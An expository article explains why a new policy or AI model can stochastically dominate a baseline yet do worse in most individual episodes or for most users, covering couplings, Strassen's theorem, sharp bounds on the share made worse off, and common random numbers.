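# Better Overall or Better Every Time: Stochastic Dominance over a Baseline and Harm to Particular Episodes and Users

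## What it means to do better than a baseline

First-order stochastic dominance is a way of ranking two uncertain prospects by their full distributions of possible outcomes, rather than by their averages alone. Statisticians were using it by the 1940s, economists later adopted it as a rule for choosing between risky options, and machine learning researchers now apply it to the behaviour of trained systems.

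A company can correctly report that the new version of its assistant dominates the old one in this technical sense when the new version does worse than the old one would have done in half of all conversations, or even in most of them. The losses may fall on the same people every time. This kind of dominance therefore does not imply that nobody will be worse off after the update, though a user who reads the report will probably take it that way.

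The usual wording makes the mistake easy to make. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) says that an upward shift in a lottery, as measured by stochastic dominance, "makes all agents better ...". In context, this means that every agent who prefers more to less would prefer the improved lottery before the draw. An agent can still end up with less than that same agent would have under the old lottery.

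### Policies, episodes and returns

A *policy* is a rule for acting: for each situation it fixes what to do next, or the probability of doing each thing. A clinic's treatment guideline is a policy, and so is a language model's way of choosing its next word. One complete run of a policy, such as one conversation or one car trip, is an *episode*. The total score of an episode is its *return*, and higher is better. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the return of a policy $\pi$ as

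$$Z^{\pi} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is random, since users and surroundings differ from one run to the next and the policy itself may involve chance.

The *baseline policy* is the policy a new one has to beat, usually the one already in use. Much work on "safe policy improvement" starts from such a baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as finding, from a fixed set of data, a policy that improves on the baseline with high probability. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives a procedure that adopts a new policy only when a lower confidence bound on its average gain in value is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the procedure's error rate stayed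 at or below 0.05. An error here means that an unlucky sample led the procedure to adopt a policy whose *average* value is no better than the baseline's. The error rate doesn't measure how many individuals do worse under a correctly adopted policy.

### Thresholds, quantiles and utilities

The basic tool for comparing whole distributions is the *cumulative distribution function*, $F(x)$, which is the probability that the return is $x$ or lower. As $x$ increases, $F(x)$ rises from 0 to 1.

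Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, defines first-order stochastic dominance by thresholds in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). Pick any level of outcome $x$. The new policy must be at least as likely as the baseline to reach $x$, and for some $x$ it must be more likely. In terms of the cumulative functions,

$$F_{\text{new}}(x) \le F_{\text{old}}(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \text{ with } < \text{ for some } x.$$

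The lower curve is better because it puts less probability on bad returns. When the score is a cost, the inequality is reversed. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model's replies by how harmful they are, so the new model's costs should be stochastically smaller than the old model's.

People who evaluate learning systems often read dominance off a plot. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends drawing each method's performance as a curve, and one method dominates another if its whole curve lies on the better side. These curves cover a family of related tasks rather than repeated runs of a single task, so it helps to check what a curve covers before interpreting it.

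An equivalent definition uses *quantiles*. The quantile at level $q$ is the smallest return $x$ for which $F(x)$ reaches $q$. At $q = 0.5$ it is the median, and at $q = 0.1$ it marks off the worst tenth of episodes. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, cite a 1978 proof by Levy and Kroll that one distribution dominates another exactly when all its quantiles are at least as high and at least one is higher. So the new policy's 0.1 quantile must be at least as high as the old policy's, and the same goes for the median and every other quantile. The worst tenth may contain different episodes under the two policies.

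There is also a characterisation in terms of what people want. A *utility function* $u$ converts a return into how much somebody values it, and it is non-decreasing if a higher return never counts as worse. Wu and colleagues state the theorem, due to Hadar and Russell in 1969: $F_{\text{new}}(x) \le F_{\text{old}}(x)$ for every $x$ if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(Z_{\text{new}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Z_{\text{old}})] \ \text{ for every non-decreasing } u.$$

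*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) adds the condition that both expectations must be well defined, which can fail for distributions with very heavy tails. The expected-utility definition implies the threshold definition, because a utility function that is 1 for returns of at least $x$ and 0 otherwise has an expected value equal to the probability of reaching $x$.

This theorem is the main reason stochastic dominance is so widely accepted. A very cautious person and a reckless gambler will disagree about many pairs of lotteries, but neither will rank a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, so the two can be ranked without first settling the right attitude to risk. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory of choice, in philosophy or economics, that violates stochastic dominance. This agreement is only about which lottery to pick.

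### Two tickets on one coin

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney gives the example of two tickets that pay out on the flip of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The Tails ticket pays 2 on tails and nothing on heads.

Both tickets are certain to pay at least 0, and both have probability 0.5 of paying at least 1. The Tails ticket also has probability 0.5 of paying at least 2, which the Heads ticket never does, so the Tails ticket dominates. Comparing quantiles gives the same result, since the bottom half of each distribution is 0 and the top half is 2 for the Tails ticket and 1 for the Heads ticket. The expected utility is $\tfrac12 u(0) + \tfrac12 u(2)$ for the Tails ticket and $\tfrac12 u(0) + \tfrac12 u(1)$ for the Heads ticket, so the Heads ticket's is never higher for any non-decreasing $u$.

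The coin lands heads half the time. When it does, the holder of the Tails ticket gets nothing but would have gotten 1 with the other ticket.

*Statewise dominance* is a stronger relation, and it fails here. A new policy statewise dominates the baseline when it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. A state specifies everything chance decides, which here is how the coin lands. The Tails ticket is better in one state and worse in the other, so neither ticket statewise dominates the other.

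First-order dominance misses the loss on heads because of a property called *anonymity*, which means that reassigning outcomes among equally likely states does not change the verdict. If the Tails ticket paid out on heads instead of tails, it would still have an even chance of 2 and an even chance of 0, so every threshold comparison would come out the same. But the changed ticket would beat the Heads ticket on heads and tie with it on tails, which is statewise dominance. Tarsney notes that whenever one option stochastically dominates another, reshuffling its outcomes among equally likely states, in a fine enough division of the possibilities, can make it statewise dominant.

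Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, distinguish gambles from lotteries. A gamble assigns a prize to each state, while a lottery lists only outcomes and their probabilities. With two gambles, one can ask what would have happened in the same state under the other choice. That question has no answer for two lotteries, because a lottery doesn't specify which outcome occurs in which state. First-order dominance is a relation between lotteries.

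Welfare economics applies the same property to people. A rule for scoring a society is anonymous if swapping who gets what does not change the score. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) writes this as $W(x_\sigma) = W(x)$, where $x$ lists everyone's welfare and $\sigma$ is any reordering of finitely many places in the list. Ethicists and decision theorists disagree about whether a comparison *ought* to be anonymous, and the formal property does not settle the dispute.

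### Putting the two outcomes side by side

To discuss losses in particular episodes, we have to specify which outcomes of the new policy occur with which outcomes of the old. A *coupling* does this with a joint distribution of the two random outcomes that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. For finite distributions, Chittepu and colleagues describe it as a table of non-negative numbers whose row sums give one distribution and whose column sums give the other. Many different tables can have the same row and column sums.

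How often the Tails ticket pays less than the Heads ticket depends on how their outcomes are linked. If both depend on one coin, as in the story, it pays less half the time. If each ticket has its own coin, it pays less only when the Heads ticket wins and the Tails ticket loses, which is a quarter of the time. If the printer has changed the label so that both win on heads, it never pays less. The two payoff distributions are the same in all three versions, so first-order dominance gives the same result. But the versions differ in the *share made worse off*, the fraction of episodes or people whose outcome is lower under the new policy than it would have been under the baseline.

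*Coupled dominance* holds when the new policy's outcome is never below the baseline's under a stated coupling. The coupling has to be stated because whenever one distribution dominates another, there is some coupling under which its outcome is never lower. That coupling may be unrelated to how the two policies would perform in the same conversation or with the same patient.

Manski and Mullahy make a related distinction between two calculations that are easy to confuse. One can subtract the quantiles of one distribution from those of the other, or take the difference in each case and find the quantiles of those differences. When both tickets depend on the same coin flip, subtracting quantiles gives 0 across the bottom half and 1 across the top half, which seems to show a change with no losers. Taking the difference in each case gives −1 on heads and 2 on tails. Both calculations average 0.5,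 but only the second shows the loss on heads.

Dominance can be read as "everyone improves" if a particular coupling of the two distributions is right. In *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016) imagine athletes under an old and a new training programme. They treat results under each programme as a non-decreasing function of natural talent, so a more gifted athlete never finishes behind a less gifted one. An athlete at the 30th percentile under the old programme is then at the 30th percentile under the new one, and comparing quantiles compares each athlete's own results under the two programmes. On that assumption, dominance does mean that no athlete does worse. But if the new programme suits different athletes and changes the ranking, many athletes can do worse without any change to either distribution, and comparing two separate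 groups, one per programme, would not reveal it.

### When the outcomes belong to different people

The same thing can happen without chance if two people take the place of the coin's two faces. Under the baseline, Ruth gets 1 and Omar gets nothing. Under the new policy, Ruth gets nothing and Omar gets 2. The distribution across the population has improved in the sense of first-order dominance, as it did for the tickets, but Ruth is certain to be worse off.

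Economists have a stricter standard. A change is an *ex-post Pareto improvement* if it leaves no one with a worse actual outcome and someone with a better one. Manski and Mullahy point out that this standard treats each member of the population as a named individual. Planners usually care only about the distribution of welfare, and when identities don't matter, stochastic dominance replaces the Pareto standard. That is reasonable for a planner, but a change can meet the dominance standard and still leave Ruth worse off.

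An *ex-ante Pareto improvement* makes someone's prospects better and no one's worse, judged before chance is resolved. Tarsney and colleagues use a demanding version in which each person's own lottery must be at least as good by stochastic dominance. Replacing everyone's Heads ticket with a Tails ticket meets this standard because it improves each holder's prospects. But if all the tickets depend on a single coin and it lands heads, everyone ends up worse off than they would have been with Heads tickets.

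The word "Pareto" can refer to different standards. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) defines Pareto superiority person by person, then defines a weaker "stochastic" version that compares average utility among people who share the same preferences. The weaker version allows some people in such a group to be worse off as long as the group's average doesn't fall.

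| Relation | What it compares | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean | The two average returns | Separate samples of episodes from each policy |
| First-order stochastic dominance | The chance of reaching each level of return | Separate samples, large enough to cover the tails |
| Coupled dominance | Pairs of outcomes under a stated coupling | Both distributions and the pairing rule, or runs paired by that rule |
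| Statewise dominance | The two outcomes in each state | Both outcomes in every state, from exact replay or a full model |
| Ex-ante Pareto improvement | Each person's prospects under the two policies | A distribution of outcomes for each person under each policy |
| Ex-post Pareto improvement | Each person's actual outcome and the outcome that person would have had | Both outcomes for the same person, though ordinary life supplies only one |

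Some evaluations do collect paired data. *EviCraft* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, starts every model from identical snapshots of the same ten worlds for each task, with five repetitions per world under each test condition. It then averages the repetitions within each world and reports the mean difference across worlds. Pairing makes that mean more precise, but the mean doesn't show how many worlds or individual runs differed in the opposite direction.

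First-order dominance is hard to establish, even though the entries in the last column are undemanding. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues explain that no useful statistical test can confirm it from samples, because a change far out in a tail, too small to detect in any sample, can create or destroy the relation. People sometimes report a test that finds no evidence *against* dominance as proof of it, but such a result is weaker than proof. Samples can support a relaxed claim, for instance that the quantiles are in the right order except over a small part of the range.

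Statewise dominance implies first-order stochastic dominance if the state with the strict gain has positive probability, and first-order dominance implies a mean at least as high if the means exist. Coupled dominance under even one coupling also implies that the new distribution is at least as good at every threshold. An ex-post Pareto improvement that holds for every outcome of chance is also an ex-ante one, and the demanding version of ex-ante improvement also improves the distribution across the whole population.

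Dominance also implies coupled dominance, but only under some coupling. A distribution that is at least as good at every threshold can still do worse in some cases under a particular coupling. The other implications hold in one direction only. The Tails ticket is dominant without being statewise dominant. A higher mean without dominance is common, and *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) reports a recent example. Over 62 tasks, an agent called DSH had a higher mean score than one called OpenClaw, but under one of the scoring protocols it scored lower at the 10th percentile. Someone who cares mostly about the worst results would therefore have a reason to stay with OpenClaw. If DSH had been ahead at every percentile, that reason would no longer apply, but we still wouldn't know on how many of the 62 tasks OpenClaw did better.

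## Ten episodes: a dominant policy that loses nine of them

The Tails ticket dominates the Heads ticket but still loses to it half the time. When returns can take more values, a dominant policy can lose far more often, as in the example below, where it loses nine of ten episodes.

An episode's *seed* is the state of the world in that episode, named after the number that starts a random number generator. This example has ten equally likely seeds. On seed $k$ the baseline returns $k$. The new policy returns 10.5 on seed 1 and $k - 0.5$ on seeds 2 through 10.

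| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| New policy | 10.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Change | +9.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Sorted from lowest to highest, the new policy's returns are 1.5, 2.5, and so on up to 10.5, and the baseline's are 1, 2, and so on up to 10. The new policy is 0.5 higher at every rank, so it is higher at every quantile, and its mean is 6 against 5.5. The new policy reaches any given threshold on at least as many seeds as the baseline does. For example, both reach 5 on six of the ten seeds, but the new policy reaches 5.5 on six and the baseline on five. The new policy therefore has first-order stochastic dominance over the baseline, even though it does worse on nine of the ten seeds.

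Both can be true because the seeds change rank. Seed 1 moves from last place to first, and each of the other nine seeds drops one place. Each of those nine loses a full point by dropping a place and gains half a point from the rise at every place, for a net loss of half a point.

### The same returns, paired differently

The share of episodes made worse off depends on the coupling, meaning how the two policies' returns are paired, even when both distributions stay the same. If we match ranks, 1.5 goes with 1, 2.5 goes with 2, and no episode gets worse. If we draw the two returns independently, there are 100 equally likely pairs. The new return $i + 0.5$ is below the baseline return $j$ whenever $j$ is greater than $i$, which happens in 45 pairs, or 45% of the time. The pairing in the table, which we can call the shift, makes 90% of episodes worse.

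*On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller medical version of this example. A patient's score, where higher is worse, is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 under the control treatment and 1, 3 or 5 under the new one. If the two scores are independent, the new treatment harms a third of patients. If it lowers every patient's score by one point, it harms nobody. If patients who would score 2, 4 and 6 under the control instead score 3, 5 and 1 respectively, it harms two thirds.

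They were correcting a real mistake. A 2016 article by Demidenko in *The American Statistician*, which became one of the journal's most downloaded, recommended a measure called the D-value, the probability that a random patient from the treatment group has a higher outcome than a random patient from the control group. The article described it as the proportion of patients who get worse after the treatment. One of its examples was a weight-loss drug that left patients a pound lighter on average than a placebo did, with a D-value of 0.486. If the drug took exactly one pound off every patient, it would harm no one, but the D-value would still be 0.486.

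The D-value, like the 45% above, is calculated from independent draws. It equals the share of patients harmed if a patient's outcome under one treatment is independent of the same patient's outcome under the other. Greenland and colleagues call this assumption untenable, because a patient has the same age, sex and genome under either treatment.

The 45% has another weakness as evidence about an update. If the baseline is run twice, independently, the second run also scores below the first in 45 pairs out of 100. The half-point improvement doesn't change this figure because it only turns the ten ties into wins.

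### Why independent draws never give more than half

Under dominance the independent-draws figure can't go above 50%, and the proof is short. Let $X$ be the new policy's return and $Y$ the baseline's, drawn independently, and let $Y'$ be another independent draw from the baseline. Dominance means that $X$ is no more likely than $Y'$ to fall below any given level $y$. Averaging over the possible values of $Y$ gives

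$$P(X < Y) \le P(Y' < Y).$$

The right-hand side compares the baseline with itself. By symmetry, $Y'$ is as likely to be below $Y$ as above it. It can't be both, so neither probability exceeds one half.

The first step of this argument doesn't need independence. De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013) prove in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* that, for any fixed link between the ranks of the two outcomes, improving one distribution never lowers the chance that its outcome is at least as high as the other's. The worst case for a dominant policy is therefore when the two distributions are identical, and the chance of doing at least as well as the baseline then depends only on the link. That chance is at least even under independence and is 100% when the ranks match, but other links guarantee much less.

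So a developer who compares separate runs may correctly find that the new model "wins at least half the time," but it can still lose to the baseline more than half the time when the two are compared on the same episodes.

### Strassen's theorem

Pairing outcomes by rank removed every loss in the ten-episode example, and Strassen's theorem explains why such a pairing exists. *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* (Lindvall, 1999) states that if one distribution dominates another, random outcomes from the two can be paired so that the one from the better distribution is never lower. Volker Strassen's 1965 paper mentions the theorem only briefly, as one application of a more general result.

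For ordinary numerical returns the proof takes a few lines. Write $Q(u)$ for the quantile function, the smallest $x$ at which $F(x)$ is at least $u$. Draw a single number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

$$Y^* = Q_{\text{old}}(U), \qquad X^* = Q_{\text{new}}(U).$$

These have the right distributions, because $Q(U) \le x$ exactly when $U \le F(x)$, which has probability $F(x)$. Dominance means that $F_{\text{new}}(x) \le F_{\text{old}}(x)$ for every $x$. So wherever $F_{\text{new}}$ is at least $u$, $F_{\text{old}}$ is too, and the smallest $x$ at which $F_{\text{old}}$ is at least $u$ can't be larger than the smallest $x$ at which $F_{\text{new}}$ is. Therefore $Y^* \le X^*$ for every value of $U$.

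In the example, any $U$ above 0.3 and up to 0.4 gives a baseline return of 4 and a new return of 4.5, so the construction matches returns by rank. Conversely, if $X^*$ is never below $Y^*$, then whenever $X^*$ is at most $x$, so is $Y^*$, and the inequality between the two cumulative functions follows.

The theorem shows only that the two policies' returns can be paired so that the new policy never does worse. The proof uses the number $U$ to construct this pairing, but a real episode need not contain anything like $U$. The policies in the table satisfy the theorem's condition, yet the new policy loses on nine seeds because the way the two policies use chance pairs their returns differently from the proof.

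Even pairings without losses can distribute the gains very differently for the same two distributions. Suppose another update produces the returns 2, 3, ..., 10 and 10.5. Under matched ranks, all ten episodes get a little better. Another pairing leaves nine episodes unchanged and raises the one that scored 1 to 10.5. Lindvall proved that under dominance there is always a coupling that, like the second pairing, has no losses and leaves as many outcomes unchanged as any coupling could.

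The theorem also covers outcomes that aren't single numbers, such as scores on several scales, though Lindvall thought that an easy proof exists only for finite sets and for the real line. Jaffe and Raban (2025), in *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem Beyond Regular Orders*, study orderings too irregular for the standard proof. For these orderings, couplings can make the probability of a loss arbitrarily small, but in some cases no single coupling makes it zero.

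### The smallest and largest possible share

If all we have is the two distributions, the best we can do is find the range of shares that they allow. Pick any level $y$. An episode is certainly not a loss if the baseline's return is at most $y$ and the new one is at least $y$. The probability that both hold is at least $P(Y \le y) + P(X \ge y) - 1$, which equals $P(Y \le y) - P(X < y)$, so losses can take up at most the rest. In the other direction, an episode certainly is a loss if the new return is below $y$ and the baseline's is above it, and that has probability at least $P(X < y) - P(Y \le y)$. Both statements hold for every $y$, so we can choose whichever $y$ gives the tightest limit:

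$$\sup_y \big[P(X<y) - P(Y\le y)\big] \;\le\; P(X<Y) \;\le\; 1 + \inf_y \big[P(X<y) - P(Y\le y)\big].$$

These bounds are *sharp*, meaning they are the tightest that follow from the two distributions alone. Kolmogorov posed the underlying question, and Makarov and Rüschendorf independently answered it in 1982. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives this form for the fraction negatively affected by a treatment, and a version that uses personal data to narrow the range.

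To check the example, let $y$ be a whole number $k$ from 1 to 10. The new policy has $k - 1$ returns below $k$ and the baseline has $k$ returns at or below it, so the bracket is $-0.1$. The bracket keeps that value up to and including $y = k + 0.5$, then is 0 until the next whole number. The infimum is $-0.1$ and the supremum is 0, so the share made worse off lies between 0% and 90%. Rank matching gives 0% and the shift gives 90%. No pairing could make all ten episodes worse, because the new policy's return of 10.5 is higher than every baseline return.

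Under dominance the lower bound is always zero, by Strassen's theorem. Dominance also gives $P(X<y) \le P(Y<y)$, so the bracket in the upper bound is at most $-P(Y=y)$. The share made worse off therefore can't exceed one minus the probability of the baseline's most common return. With ten equally likely returns this limit is 90%, and with three it is two thirds, the figure Greenland and colleagues found.

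With a continuous range of returns there is no most common value, and this limit disappears. De Santis and colleagues build a family of examples that work like the shift. Let the baseline's return be uniform between 0 and 1. When it is above 0.01, the second policy's return is 0.01 lower, and when it is 0.01 or below, the second policy's return is 0.99 higher. Both returns have the same uniform distribution, yet the second is lower 99% of the time. Adding 0.005 to every return of the second policy makes it strictly dominant, but it is still lower 99% of the time. With a step smaller than 0.01, the share can be made as close to 100% as one likes. It can't reach 100%, because a policy that returned less in every episode could not have the better distribution.

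Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, work out when some pairing attains the bounds exactly and when pairings can only come close. If at least one of the two outcomes is discrete, as any test score is, some pairing always attains them. They also correct an error in Fan and Park's widely used 2010 version of the bounds. The correction concerns ties and is why one inequality in the formula is strict and the other is not.

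Their illustration has three possible results, 0, 1 and 2. The control treatment gives these with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the new treatment with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The older formula gives a minimum of zero for the share of people who fall from 2 to 0, but the correct minimum is 20%. If higher results are better, the control treatment dominates, so switching to the new one is a change for the worse. The switch leaves between 40% and 70% of people worse off, depending on how results under the two treatments are paired.

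A better distribution limits harm if the improvement is large enough. Greenland and colleagues report that, for two bell curves with the same spread, a treatment can look better in independent draws and still harm most patients if the means are less than about 1.35 standard deviations apart. Statisticians sometimes call this Hand's paradox. The formula above gives the same cut-off. It also implies that a treatment with an improvement of half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for many treatments, could harm up to about 80% of patients.

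### When the outcome is only success or failure

Many evaluations record only whether an episode succeeded. Score success as 1 and failure as 0, and let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the two success rates. At $y = 0$ the upper-bound expression is $1 - (1 - p_{\text{old}})$, which is $p_{\text{old}}$. At $y = 1$ it is $1 + (1 - p_{\text{new}}) - 1$, which is $1 - p_{\text{new}}$. Other values of $y$ give nothing smaller. Half-way between 0 and 1 the lower-bound expression is $p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}$. The result is

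$$\max(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}},\, 0) \;\le\; P(\text{worse off}) \;\le\; \min(p_{\text{old}},\, 1 - p_{\text{new}}).$$

One can also see the upper bound without the formula. A person is worse off only if they succeed under the baseline and fail under the new policy, so the share of people worse off can't exceed the baseline's success rate or the new policy's failure rate. If the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, at most 10% of cases got worse, and if 10% did, 20% got better. Kallus gives the example of a website with two designs, where the click rate is 50% under each. Changing the design may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of all users stop clicking and the other half start.

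For yes/no outcomes, dominance just means that the new policy has a higher success rate. The rise in the success rate equals the share of gains minus the share of losses, so losses can't outnumber gains or exceed half of all cases. The nine-in-ten result therefore needs a graded outcome, and converting graded scores to pass or fail before comparing two policies may hide it. With a pass mark of 5 in the ten-episode example, both policies pass six seeds out of ten. Seed 1 changes from fail to pass, seed 5 changes from pass to fail, and the other eight small losses don't appear in the results.

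### How many losses, and how large

The shift produces as many losses as the two distributions allow, but each loss is only half a point. Pairing the best new return with the worst old one, the second best with the second worst, and so on gives fewer losses, most of them much bigger. The baseline return $j$ is then paired with $11.5 - j$, and the new policy loses for $j$ from 6 to 10, by 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. We can compare pairings by their average shortfall over all episodes, counting an episode that is not a loss as zero.

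| Pairing | Share made worse off | Average shortfall per episode | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched ranks | 0% | 0 | none |
| Independent draws | 45% | 1.425 | 8.5 |
| Shift | 90% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Best with worst | 50% | 2.25 | 8.5 |

The best-with-worst pairing loses five episodes in ten, compared with nine for the shift, but its average shortfall is five times as large. It is therefore worse for someone who worries about a user being badly let down. In every row the average gain exceeds the average shortfall by 0.5, because the difference between the means doesn't depend on the pairing.

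Judging an update by the count alone means preferring whichever policy does at least as well as the other in at least half of all episodes, a relation statisticians call *stochastic precedence*. Unlike dominance, it uses the pairing, but *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) warns that a gambler who relies on it alone may run into trouble. It can also be cyclic. Take three equally likely seeds and three policies with returns (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1), which all have the same distribution. The first policy beats the second on two of the three seeds, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

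Counting losses can also overstate the harm. Suppose the update from the ten-episode example is repeated, so that in each round the seed with the lowest return gains 9.5 and the other nine lose 0.5. Each new policy dominates the previous one but does worse on nine seeds. After ten rounds, each seed has gained 9.5 once and lost 0.5 nine times, so it is 5 points up. A rule that rejected any update with a majority of losses would have blocked all ten rounds and kept every seed 5 points lower. Every seed comes out ahead only because a different one gains each round. If the updates stop after the first round, nine seeds are left with their losses.

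### One person with many episodes, many people with one

Something similar can happen within one person's use of a system. Suppose a user goes through $n$ episodes and each one draws a fresh seed. Under the shift, an episode changes the user's return by +9.5 with probability 0.1 and by −0.5 with probability 0.9, an average gain of 0.5. If $J$ is the number of times that seed 1 comes up, the change in the user's total is

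$$9.5J - 0.5(n - J) = 10J - 0.5n,$$

which is positive when $J$ is more than a twentieth of $n$. We expect $J$ to be about a tenth of $n$, so time is on the user's side. After one episode the chance of being ahead is 10%. After ten it is 65%, since a single lucky seed is enough. After 100 it is about 94%, and after 1,000 the chance of not being ahead is below one in ten million.

This is the law of large numbers, and it needs only a higher mean, which dominance guarantees whenever the means exist. The pairing affects how long the user has to wait to be ahead. If the change per episode has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of not being ahead after $n$ independent episodes is at most $\sigma^2/(n\mu^2)$ by Chebyshev's inequality, which gives $36/n$ for the shift and $132/n$ for the best-with-worst pairing. These bounds are crude, but they show that large losses take longer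 to average out than small ones, even when there are fewer of them.

The argument also assumes that returns add up for the user, so that a very good episode makes up for several poor ones. It fails if one bad episode can end the series, or if the user doesn't get a new seed each episode. A user's "seed" might be something lasting, such as a medical condition or a dialect the model handles badly, and then the same change recurs every time. A user stuck on seed 7 loses half a point per episode, or 50 points over 100 episodes.

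Medicine has the same distinction. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* covers trials that switch a single patient back and forth between treatments, and describes a model in which each patient's difference from the average effect is permanent. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, explain that an ordinary trial can't separate such a lasting difference from the ups and downs a patient would have had anyway. Separating them requires giving each participant both treatments more than once. These trials are rare because they are slow and expensive, and they assume that one treatment's effect wears off before the next begins. Software makes them easier to run, at least where a user's earlier episodes don't affect later ones.

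If 1,000 different people get one episode each, again with fresh seeds, the total return rises by about 500 points, just as it would for one person with 1,000 episodes, but about 900 of the people end up worse off than under the baseline. Before the draw, each of them had a better lottery than the baseline offered. Each also had a 90% chance of getting less than the baseline would have given on the same seed, with no later episode to make up the loss. For one person with many episodes, a single gain of 9.5 offsets nineteen losses of 0.5, but here the gains and losses go to different people.

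## Two policies run from the same start with the same random seed

The table of ten episodes gave two returns for each seed, so we knew what the baseline would have returned in each episode. This is harder to know for a real system, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the user's replies also depend on chance. If a conversation goes badly under a new model, "the same conversation under the old model" might mean one with the same opening message but new chance events after it, which has a range of possible outcomes. It might also mean a conversation in which every chance event turns out as it did before, which has only one outcome.

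### Chance as an input

We can make the one-outcome reading exact by collecting every random number that an episode might need into one list, $U$. The return is then a fixed function of the policy and the list, $R = f(\pi, U)$, and we compare the policies within one episode by comparing $f(\pi_{\text{new}}, U)$ with $f(\pi_{\text{old}}, U)$. *PEGASUS* (2013) builds a planning method on a simulator of this kind, which takes its random numbers from outside instead of generating them. Once those numbers are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

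Running two policies on one list is the method of *common random numbers*. It goes back to simulations of the 1950s, according to Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. People mostly use it to save computing time. For two returns $X$ and $Y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y).$$

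Using the same seed for both policies doesn't change the average difference between them. But if both tend to do well on the same lists, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for adapting the sensors of robot teams, runs the current settings and a candidate on the same draws and adopts the candidate only if the return goes up, so less noise means fewer wrong decisions. How much the noise falls depends on the correlation. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which tests the method on an economic simulation, notes that pairing does no better than separate runs when outcomes on the same seed are uncorrelated.

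Pairing therefore affects only how many runs are needed to estimate the average, since enough separate runs would give the same answer. But a wrong pairing can give the wrong share of episodes made worse off, however many runs there are.

### How runs with one seed drift apart

A seed fixes a computer's sequence of random numbers, and a program normally takes the next number whenever it needs one. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show how this can go wrong in a simulated epidemic with two people. The program uses the first number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, it uses the second for the incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 catches it. If person 1 is vaccinated and the first number no longer leads to an infection, the program skips the incubation time and uses the second number for person 2's infection instead.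 Person 2 may then catch the disease because person 1 was vaccinated, though nothing in the model connects them. Even a placebo can have this effect if the program draws an extra number to check whether it worked.

Klein and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated package of care against severe bleeding after childbirth, which by design could only help. They ran 250 seeds with and without the package, simulating 100,000 people in each run. When all the random draws came from one sequence, the run with the package didn't reliably have fewer maternal deaths than the run with the same seed and no package. It always did once they matched the draws event by event. Yet the two methods gave indistinguishable results for each scenario on its own, so those results couldn't show which pairing was faulty. Matching the draws also cut the number of runs needed for a given precision, by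 a factor of 38 when the package reached 10% of mothers and 3 when it reached 90%.

The fix is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2, day 5", so that skipping one event doesn't change the numbers used for the others. The modeller then has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who sees one health worker in the first run and a different one in the second, because the first worker is away. If the label identifies the appointment, the patient gets the same random number in both runs. If it identifies the patient and the worker, the second run uses a new number, and there is no way to say whether the change of staff infected this patient. They regard this as a modelling choice that can't be automated. The same difficulty arises in conversations. If the new assistant asks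 a clarifying question that the old one would have skipped, the user's next message answers that question and has no clear counterpart in the old run.

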